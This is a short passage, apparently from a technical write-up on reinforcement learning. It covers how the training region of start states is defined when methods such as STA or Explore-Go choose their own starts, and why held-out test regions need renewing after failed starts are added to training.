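With one variable, the developer could keep widening the training region until it reached 0.5, which would leave no solvable starts outside it. With twelve variables, developers usually don't know where the solvable set ends and can't train the policy densely throughout it.

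Methods that choose their own starting states also make the boundary of the training range harder to find. Under STA or Explore-Go, the range includes every state where an episode began, so the environment's settings no longer describe it. A tester needs a record of these states to tell which test starts are new. STA's relay tests are fairly convincing here because the test states came from agents that had no part in its training, although some may still resemble states the trained agent had already visited.

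Developers who add starting states that the policy failed in testing to the training set also need a new held-out region after each round, because the old test then measures only how well the policy has learned the starts it was given.
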